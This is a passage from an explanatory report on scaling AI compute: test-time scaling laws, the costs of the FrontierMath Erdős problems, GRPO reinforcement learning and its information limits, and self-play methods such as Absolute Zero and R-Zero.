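If developers know that a model will make many attempts at each problem, they may want to train it differently from the start. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extend the Chinchilla law to cover this case. They add the number of attempts, $k$, to the number of weights, $N$, and training tokens, $D$:

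$$L(N,D,k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

Here $L$ is the average negative logarithm of coverage on a set of test problems, so lower is still better. $G$ sets how much making few attempts raises $L$, and $\gamma$ sets how fast that increase shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The developer has one compute budget for training, $6ND$, and another for answering, $2Nk$ per token. Under a fixed answering budget, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts.

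A second version of the method predicts coverage directly. It models success rates across problems with a Beta distribution, because using the average *p* for every problem would overestimate coverage. Both versions recommend much smaller models trained on much more text than the Chinchilla rule does.

The researchers tested this on 106 models with 5 million to 901 million weights. One of the eight tasks was LAMBADA, in which the model must guess the last word of a passage. On that task, a model with 37 million weights reached 49.9% coverage, while the best Chinchilla-style model within the same budgets, with 455 million weights, reached 27.3%. The small model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per weight and the larger one on about 21, according to the $6ND$ formula. The small model could make 27 attempts for every two by the larger one.

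The heavily trained small models scored higher on all eight tasks, though on some tasks both scores were tiny (0.14% against 0.07% on ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions). They also scored higher after finetuning on three of the tasks, but the best ratio of training text to weights was somewhat lower after finetuning, which fits earlier findings that heavily trained models are harder to finetune.

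Developers already train models on more data per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio to save on running costs. Roberts and colleagues give them a further reason to do so, but their forecasts reach training runs of $10^{25}$ operations, about 400,000 times the largest budget they tested. More importantly, they measure success by coverage, which is the same as assuming a perfect verifier that costs nothing to run. Without one, a single attempt by the larger model could well be the better choice. The sensible model size therefore seems to depend on the task, with many attempts by a smaller model suiting formal proofs much better than legal advice.

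### A fixed budget for open mathematics

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an unusually open test of what more computing achieves, also in formal proof. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A program checks the result, so selecting the right attempt is easy. The drawback is that a model may find a valid argument and still run out of money before it finishes writing it in Lean.

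In the official run, five models each made one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. The other four models solved none. Epoch made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying set-ups. Over all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems, and the total cost was more than $220,000.

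Epoch AI estimates that the official Astra run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem, compared with about $44,000 over all attempts. The $20,000 estimate is probably too low. According to a footnote in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the harness metered Astra at about half its actual price, so the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. At those prices, the run would have cost about $37,000, or about $19,000 per solution. On either estimate, the extra solutions cost considerably more than the first two.

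The results for individual problems show how unequal the chances were:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Of these 192 attempts, 14 succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt had had that chance of success, Astra should have solved about a dozen of the 61 problems in the table, instead of five. Every attempt that solved one of the three extra problems cost more than $300, so repeating the $300 attempts might not have been enough. Astra apparently needed longer attempts as well as more of them. Epoch varied both the length and the number of attempts, so the design can't separate their effects. Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study.

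A problem that goes unsolved at one computing budget may still be solvable. According to Epoch AI's results page, also called *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Without knowing what those proofs cost to produce, nobody outside the company can say how much was due to a better model and how much to more computing per problem.

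### Who pays, and for how long?

A developer pays for training once and can spread the expense over every later use. Toby Ord argues that gains from extra computing at answer time lack this advantage. Suppose a developer could reach the same ability by spending either $100 million more on training or ten cents more on each answer. The extra training becomes the cheaper option after a billion answers. A popular model can pass that point, and the cost of answering keeps rising with use.

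In OpenAI's launch chart for o1, raising the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to about 80% took roughly 100 times as much computing per question. Ord concludes that developers take on a lasting economic burden as they rely more on test-time compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that these costs recur with each use but argues that they fall quickly. Newer small models match older large ones, often because they are trained on the larger models' reasoning. Models also learn to reason in fewer tokens, and both chips and the software that runs the models improve. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to around fivefold a year.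 Overall, Epoch estimates that the cost of a given ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), found the same range for the price of a given benchmark score, but they relied partly on Epoch's data, so this is not independent confirmation. They also noted that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks had come from using more expensive models, so the cost of a run at the frontier could rise while the price of any fixed score fell.

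Epoch AI acknowledges that its trend may overstate what small models can do, since they tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, and that models below some size probably can't be capable agents. Even so, Ord and Epoch are largely describing different customers. A company that needs the same invoices processed every year will pay far less over time, while a laboratory that always wants the hardest problem any model can solve will keep paying frontier prices, because it will have moved on to the next problem by the time the last one becomes cheap.

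That second kind of customer needs to know whether the frontier itself is becoming more expensive. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that METR's time-horizon charts leave out the agents' cost. He finds moderate evidence that the cost per hour of human work replaced is rising exponentially.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion from the ratio of a model's cost to a person's cost for the same task. This ratio had not increased across successive frontier models, measured at the task length where each model succeeds half the time. Among the tasks that models completed, the ratio was no higher for long tasks than for short ones. With spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks that models could complete still doubled about every three months.

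Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains why total cost can be misleading. A model normally uses more tokens on a task that takes a person ten days than on one that takes a day, so its total cost can rise without rising relative to the human cost. It defines inference scaling as a model doing better because its cost has risen as a share of the human cost, and only this would bring AI closer to being too expensive to use.

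This comparison with human cost seems right for METR's tasks, and it weakens Ord's case for lasting economic trouble, although he is right that each use costs money. It is harder to apply to the Erdős problems. No person had solved them, so there is no human cost to compare with Astra's $617.

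## How far does reinforcement learning scale?

Long reasoning only helps a model that has learned to use it, and developers teach this mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect of a further tenfold increase in this training depends partly on how much a model can learn from each attempt.

### One training step

The usual method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. One step goes like this:

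1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, for example eight.
2. A verifier scores each attempt, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
4. The software shifts the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

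GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores and limits how much one step can change a token's probability. Without those refinements, a group of eight gives these values:

| Correct attempts | Average score | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
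| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | |

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, although the attempts use as much computing as any others. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no successes. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% of groups are all right or all wrong.

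Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, got better final results when they dropped such problems from each batch and stopped using any problem the model had solved at least 90% of the time. Developers therefore need a constant supply of problems that the current model sometimes solves, which is one reason they are interested in having models write problems.

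### How much can a pass or a fail teach?

Toby Ord argues that this kind of training gives a model very little information for the computing it takes. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, learning whether it succeeded conveys on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when *p* is one half, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula.

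In pretraining, every token gives the model new information. Ord puts this at 16 bits at most, and at about 3 bits for most of the training run, once the model can predict text fairly well. In reinforcement learning, a 10,000-token attempt with a pass/fail result gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than 3 bits. If an agent writes a million tokens before anyone checks its work, each token gives about three million times less. If only 1% of attempts succeed, both differences are twelve times larger.

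These are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord suggests that reinforcement learning can still teach narrow skills in great depth but adds little breadth, so a gain on the tasks a developer trained for is now weaker evidence of improvement on other tasks than it was in the pretraining era.

There are several replies. The first, which Ord partly accepts, is that some bits are more valuable than others. A pass or fail result always concerns the task, while much of what a model learns in pretraining concerns details such as the wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

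Developers can also provide more than one bit of feedback, for instance by giving partial credit. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) uses written critiques of failed attempts and reports convergence in less than half as many steps. The critiques have to be correct, though, and a model that writes them is less reliable than a proof checker.

Another reply is that successful reasoning can be reused as training text, which gives a model something to learn at every token. This works well when one model's reasoning is used to train another. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that had trained on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. It solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

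The model that wrote the reasoning gains less. At a 1% success rate, one success takes about 100 attempts, and the results of those attempts carry about 8 bits of information in total. Copying the successful text into the training data doesn't add to that, because apart from the result, the text came from the model itself. Reuse therefore seems to share a discovery among many models more than it reduces the work needed to make one.

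### The measured curves

The information argument doesn't say how fast scores rise in practice. Khatri and colleagues measured this in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly with a model of 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. The share of held-out problems it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. In one comparison, $B$ was about 2 for the researchers' own recipe. With that value, a run reaches 80% of the total gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times.

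The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second. This is good evidence that developers can forecast a stable run, but the ceiling in the formula applies only to one model, recipe and set of problems. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about 0.02. Larger batches and longer attempts also raised it, although longer attempts slowed early progress. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute.

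These results partly meet the three tests of a scaling regime. The fits begin at about 1,500 GPU-hours, so even the longest run covers less than a 70-fold range of compute, while some pretraining trends span a range of more than ten-million-fold. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

The S-shape may not be the right one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that nobody can reliably identify the ceiling before a run gets near it. The paper instead uses a straight line, on which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score, and finds that the model's size and amount of pretraining predict the slope.

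Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, the run with only mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming problems levelled off, in line with the S-curve. So a straight line, like the one Meta reported for its Muse Spark model, may be the middle of an S-curve. Forecasts were more accurate for mathematics than for coding and planning.

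Results outside language models are less encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which trained agents on the game Craftax, found no single log-linear law that held throughout training and argues against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary environments.

Ord has estimated how the gains from reinforcement learning compare with those from longer reasoning. On OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the AIME score only from about 33% to 66%. Longer reasoning raised it from 20% to 80% with about 100 times as much computing per question. At the rate on the charts, the same gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart that extends to o3 shows roughly the same pattern. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves results about as much as three times as many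 reasoning tokens.

He also thinks that reinforcement learning mainly made long reasoning useful in the first reasoning models. In one of his examples, training improved the answers somewhat at a fixed reasoning length, but most of the gain came from reasoning that was about 30 times as long.

Scaling up reinforcement learning adds little to total training compute while it is a small share of that total. According to Khatri and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by about 9%. If the two are equal, as an xAI chart suggested for Grok 4 in July 2025, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

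Ord estimates that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. This estimate is less certain, because he multiplied two rough conversion rates, one of them taken from charts without numbers on the compute axis. It also assumes a fixed training recipe, while Khatri and colleagues got sizeable gains from changing it. The simpler point about cost doesn't depend on either rate.

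### New ability or better odds?

Pachocki's view that reinforcement learning mostly draws out what pretraining created is hard to test on OpenAI's models. Academic researchers can test something close to it on open models by comparing coverage before and after training. If training only makes existing ability more reliable, the base model should match the trained model's coverage given enough attempts.

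Yue and colleagues found that the trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the base models solved more on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' advantage. The researchers read the reasoning behind the correct answers to 25 of the hardest school-level questions the base model had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

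The best-known evidence on the other side is the ProRL paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), who trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps. According to Khatri and colleagues, this longer training uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that the model's abilities expanded on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others.

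Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's boundary if the model would solve it given unlimited attempts. By that definition hardly any ability could be new, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. Real tests have to limit the number of attempts. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 100,000 to one in three. The base model would have about a 1% chance of solving it in 1,024 attempts, so a test with that limit would almost certainly record a new ability, and the ability would be new for anyone using the model.

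The 2026 experiments suggest that how far reinforcement learning scales depends on how well the base model can already do the task. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues mostly saw the same pattern as Yue and colleagues. On BoxNet, a planning task that their Qwen base model rarely solved, training raised single-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage at 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The training mixture also mattered, since adding 5,000 programming problems to 48,000 mathematics problems reversed the direction of the change on a set of coding contests.

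Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods that the base and trained models used on 240 questions. The trained model used fewer distinct methods per question (2.66 instead of 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those methods were not necessarily new, because a method that the base model uses in 5% of its attempts would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove that training can increase coverage at a given number of attempts without adding any new strategy, by making rare ones more common.

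Other recent studies vary in how much they can show:

- *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model with sixteen, and takes this as evidence of new capability. Making rare successes about eight times as likely would have a similar effect, and Yue and colleagues' base models often needed far more than sixteen attempts to catch up.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" ability, from a fall in coverage at 64 attempts from 0.667 to 0.633. On 30 problems, that is a difference of one.
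- *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) is better controlled, because the researchers generated the pretraining data from a known grammar and could check every step of a solution. This lets them study how the pretraining data determines which strategies reinforcement learning can later select and consolidate.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that would reconcile much of this. It argues that training improves small steps the model can already do, which then combine into solutions the base model didn't produce. For example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 60% of the time solves the whole problem 0.6% of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the whole problem 60% of the time.

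If this is right, reinforcement learning can take a model well past what its base could do in practice, as long as the base already has the component skills. The evidence comes mostly from small open models and fairly short training runs, so it is hard to say how far reinforcement learning can take frontier models.

### Why long tasks are harder

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes, so a useful insight and a detour in the same successful attempt get equal credit. These errors in credit tend to average out over many attempts, because detours also turn up in failures. Longer tasks need more attempts to average them out, because more steps share one result.

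Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, observed the problem in agents that carry out tasks on websites. They trained a Gemma model on its own successful attempts, with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 actions per attempt. With a limit of 5, the agent learned quickly but then got worse, and often stopped too early even when it was later allowed more actions. With a limit of 20, it learned slowly. It at first came to favour actions that had happened to occur in successful attempts, such as going back or trying random links, and took several rounds of training to recover.

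Their solution was to start with a limit of 10 actions and raise it to 30 during training. On WebVoyager, a test on real websites, the results were:

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| Limit of 10 throughout | 59.1% |
| Limit of 30 throughout | 45.2% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% |

Training with a long limit from the start was worse than no training. Raising the limit during training worked best overall, though not on every site.

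A task of thirty actions is still short. Lambert (2025), in *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, estimated that each attempt in current training used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and that the tasks people hoped to train on next would use 1 million to 100 million. He suspected that developers of long-running agents were mostly training them on the smaller tasks that make up a long one, then letting them run for longer. He was mildly pessimistic about training on the final result alone, but acknowledged that many researchers had expected mathematics to require feedback on each step, and simpler methods that score only the answer had worked better.

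Even with perfect credit assignment, a model would still need enough attempts to learn from. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that many copies of a model can try it from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would block them if they all practised checking out on its website. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why progress on operating ordinary computer programs has lagged behind coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. Developers can build replicas of common websites and programs, and he expects rapid progress once AI can write these replicas well.

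Nobody can build such a replica of an election, a court case or a new business. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun the same campaign with one decision changed. GRPO would therefore have only one attempt in the group, so the group average would equal that attempt's score and the advantage would always be zero. Other methods avoid this by replacing the group average with a learned estimate of the model's expected score, but learning a good estimate takes many comparable cases.

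According to Patel, the leading developers are betting that training on enough tasks that can be replayed will teach models general skills that carry over to tasks that can't. He considers this an open question and doubts that such training can replace learning from real work after deployment. Cheng and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, because training on the same mathematics problems moved their Qwen and Gemma models' scores in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

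## Can self-play replace human data?

Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of problems that the current model solves some of the time. So far people have written most of them, along with the answers or tests that verifiers rely on. Self-play would let models supply their own, and with small models it has roughly matched training on human-written problems in mathematics and programming. But all of those models had learned from human text in pretraining, and nobody has shown that the gains continue as developers scale up self-play.

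### Why it worked in board games

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and using no human games. For each position, its network gave a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program searched through many continuations, which usually produced a better move than the network's first choice. Training then shifted the network towards the moves the search had selected and towards predicting the actual winner. After three days it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, applied the same method to chess and shogi and overtook the strongest existing programs within hours.

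The method relied on exact rules, a clear winner and an opponent that improved with the learner. Exact rules let the program simulate millions of games and look ahead in each. A clear winner gave every game an indisputable score. A player that faces its own latest version wins about half the time, however strong it becomes, so the games never become too easy or too hard to learn from.

Language tasks lack some or all of this:

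| Task | Exact rules | Clear result | Opponent that improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes, from a proof checker | No |
| Programming | Yes, for running the code | As good as the tests | No |
| Legal advice | No | No | No |

Compared with Go, formal proof and programming mainly lack an opponent. A model can write problems for itself instead. But while a Go player has to win by legal moves, a problem-writer trained only to defeat the solver could write impossible problems.

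### One role writes problems, the other solves them

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model take turns as *proposer* and *solver*. One round goes like this:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different one, usually a short Python program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program. The software discards the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output becomes part of the task.
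3. The solver attempts the task several times, and Python checks its answers.
4. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns $1-s$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeeded, but earns nothing if all or none of them did.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the shared weights for both roles.

Suppose the program sorts a list and returns the last element, and the input is 3, 9, 4. The solver may have to predict the output, 9. It may have to find an input that gives 9, which can be any list with 9 as its largest number. Or it may have to write the program from a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and the software uses the other half to test the result.

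The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the combined average of a 7-billion-weight Qwen coding model on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it practised only on code. The best comparable model trained on human-curated data used about 57,000 problems and had a combined average of 48.6.

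That comparison favours self-play, because the two models started from different versions of Qwen. When self-play started from the same general-purpose version as the competitor, it scored about 46.8, which was 1.8 points below the competitor. On Llama 3.1 8B, self-play gained 3.2 points, while training on curated mathematics problems gained 4.5. Self-play therefore did about as well as training on good human-written problems, which is impressive for a method that needed none.

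*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the program that checks the answers. It uses two copies of one base model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them, and trains each in turn while the other stays frozen. The solver answers each new question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The challenger's reward is $1-2|p-\tfrac12|$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that gave this answer, minus a penalty for repeating itself. The reward is highest when half of the attempts match the label. *R-Zero* reports that Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.81 points on tests of general reasoning after three rounds.

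A later variant, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), shows the challenger keeping pace with the solver. The solver's accuracy drops sharply each time the challenger supplies a new batch of harder questions.

### Games and software

In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a miniature form of poker. The winner earns 1 and the loser −1. Because moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, the training software subtracts the average result for that game and side from each player's reward, so a player gets credit only for doing better than expected. Without this correction, the model stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and left its reasoning sections empty.

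The researchers then tested Qwen3-4B-Base on eight benchmarks of mathematics and other reasoning:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Imitating 25,000 games by a larger model | 39.7 |
| Self-play on Kuhn poker only | 43.4 |
| Self-play on all three games | 44.5 |

Surprisingly, a miniature card game accounts for most of the improvement on mathematics problems. The games cannot have taught the model much mathematics, so they probably trained it to use what it already knew. Liu and colleagues found examples of habits that carried over, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, gained only 2 points. The games are also too small to keep getting harder. Once both sides play tic-tac-toe perfectly, every game ends in a draw and the model can learn nothing more from playing.

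In December 2025, researchers at Meta described Self-play SWE-RL, a method for training software agents. A single agent inserts bugs into real code repositories, specifies them with tests, and then tries to repair them. The researchers reported gains of 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software issues, and said the agent outperformed one trained on human-written issues throughout training. The agent needed no human bug reports or tests, but people had written the repositories it practised on.

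### Self-play aimed at one problem

All these systems try to make a model better in general. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) instead used self-play as test-time compute, to improve a model on one hard problem without any way to check its answers.

They froze Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and added two *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that training can change. One adapter turns the model into a proposer and the other into a solver. For each target problem, the system trains a new pair of adapters for 50 steps:

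1. The proposer reads the target problem and, after the first step, a few earlier practice problems with their solve rates. It drafts a new practice problem and a Python program that solves it.
2. The model then rewrites the problem statement to match what the program really does and writes test inputs. Running the program on those inputs gives the correct outputs.
3. Software rejects faulty problems, for instance ones whose program crashes or always gives the same output. Each rejection costs the proposer 0.5.
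4. The solver makes eight attempts at each of 48 practice problems. Sixteen are new, and 32 are old ones that it solved between 10% and 80% of the time when it last tried them. An attempt earns 1 if it passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO updates both adapters.

One target problem is to find, for each number in a list, the largest greatest common divisor of any group of *K* numbers from the list that includes it. With the list 4, 6, 9, 12 and *K* = 2, the answer for 9 is 3, because 3 also divides 6 and 12, while 9 divides none of the others. The proposer's first problem was to find the largest number that divides at least *K* entries, and the next was to count how many entries each divisor divides. The last was to find each entry's largest divisor that divides at least *K* entries, which has the same answer as the target.

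The proposer's reward for a valid problem with solve rate $s$ is

$$r = 1-2\left|s-\tfrac12\right|$$

If the solver succeeds in 4 of 8 attempts, $s$ is one half and the reward is $1-0=1$. At 7 of 8, $s$ is three eighths above one half, so the reward is $1-2\times\tfrac38=\tfrac14$. At 8 of 8 it is $1-2\times\tfrac12=0$. The formula is the same as R-Zero's, except that $s$ counts attempts that passed the tests instead of attempts that agreed with each other. Absolute Zero's reward favours harder problems:

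| Successful attempts | Test-Time Self-Play | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The formula's exact shape may not matter much. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, put the formula that peaks at one half into Absolute Zero's code, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%.

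Yoshiyama and colleagues tested their self-play method on 28 competitive-programming problems published after Qwen3-8B's knowledge cutoff. The unmodified model had solved each problem in more than 0% but less than 70% of 512 attempts. The trained solver submitted eight programs for each target problem, and its mean@8 score was the share that were correct. Without any verifier for the target problem, self-play raised mean@8 by 35 percentage points. The researchers also tried verifiers of various strengths, which discarded some of the wrong programs before scoring. Self-play scored highest with every verifier, and its lead grew as the verifier got weaker. Most of the improvement came in the first ten steps.

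Almost all of the gain came from the 19 easier targets, which the unmodified model solved 38% of the time on average. The gain was close to zero on the other nine, which the unmodified model solved 2% of the time on average. The researchers attribute this to the proposer being unable to create a series of practice problems that leads to a solution the model hardly ever produces.

The method takes a lot of compute, since fifty steps with 48 problems and eight attempts at each come to 19,200 solver attempts for one target. With a perfect verifier, plain repeated sampling would need far fewer. Even on the hardest target, which the unmodified model solved about once in 512 attempts, 2,000 attempts would have about a 98% chance of including a correct program. So this kind of self-play makes sense when nobody can check answers to the target but a computer can check answers to similar problems.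 This is realistic in programming, where running a reference program gives the correct outputs, but legal questions have no equivalent.

### Answers the base model almost never finds

The nine failures show how much self-play depends on the base model's coverage. Chae and colleagues found a similar dependence in Absolute Zero when they compared its 3- and 7-billion-weight models to their base models on programming and mathematics tests. Self-play improved results when the models had few attempts, but the base models did slightly better with many attempts. That slight difference was not statistically significant, so self-play seems to have made correct answers more frequent without expanding or much reducing the range of problems the models could eventually solve.

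One possible remedy is to approach an unsolved problem through easier ones. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried this on 3,323 mathematical statements to be proved in Lean, using a DeepSeek prover with 7 billion parameters. For each statement the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote an easier, related one. For example, given a theorem about the sides of a triangle, it wrote a version that assumed the sides were in order of length, which the solver needs to assume when proving the original case by case.

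Self-play proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that ordinary reinforcement learning, trained on the same set, had left unproved. A second run of ordinary reinforcement learning would probably have proved a few that the first missed, so self-play's true advantage may be smaller. But the solver learned from more of a target's practice problems as it came closer to proving that target, as one would expect if the practice was helping.

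Even so, solving the easier problems has to help the model solve the target problem. Yoshiyama and colleagues think a model will probably need outside information or a much stronger search to reach answers that the base model almost never gives.

### Problems that are too much alike

A proposer can write many suitably difficult problems that teach the solver nothing useful. When Bailey and colleagues stopped showing the proposer the unproved targets and rewarded it for difficulty alone, its problems were still hard for the solver, but self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. When they showed the proposer the targets but froze its weights, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer wrote, and fewer and fewer were worth training on.

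The solver can also become too uniform. With CISPO, a training method that, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group, the solver's attempts at each problem became nearly identical. It then solved most problems either every time or never, and because the proposer gets no reward in either case, improvement stopped. Bailey and colleagues kept the attempts varied by training the solver only on successful attempts at problems it solved at most half the time. Chae and colleagues also saw the variety of outputs shrink in Absolute Zero. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, the solver's variety stayed stable and the practice programs became more diverse, but those runs lasted only 50 steps.

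Another remedy is to penalise repetition. R-Zero's penalty, as described in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), groups questions by the word sequences they share. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) takes the share of the question pool that belongs to a question's set of near-duplicates, multiplies it by ten and subtracts the result from the question's score. In a pool of 100, a question in a set of ten near-duplicates therefore loses $10\times\tfrac{10}{100}=1$ point, the most it could have earned.

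Shared wording is a crude measure of similarity. A question about two trains and one about two taps filling a bath can have almost no words in common but lead to the same equation. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, propose measuring diversity by how theorems connect to one another. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially if the theorems are well connected, even if the proposer only moves at random between neighbouring theorems. This is encouraging in theory, but it is not yet clear how closely a real proposer meets the assumptions.

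### Votes that teach the wrong answer

Training on labels from a majority vote can reinforce mistakes. Suppose five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer and the other three are right. The vote marks the wrong answer as correct, so the five wrong attempts score 1, the three right ones score 0, and the average is 0.625. With GRPO, each wrong attempt then has an advantage of +0.375 and each right one an advantage of −0.625. The update makes the wrong answer more common, so it wins the next vote by a wider margin. R-Zero and *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* both run this risk because they take their labels from the current solver.

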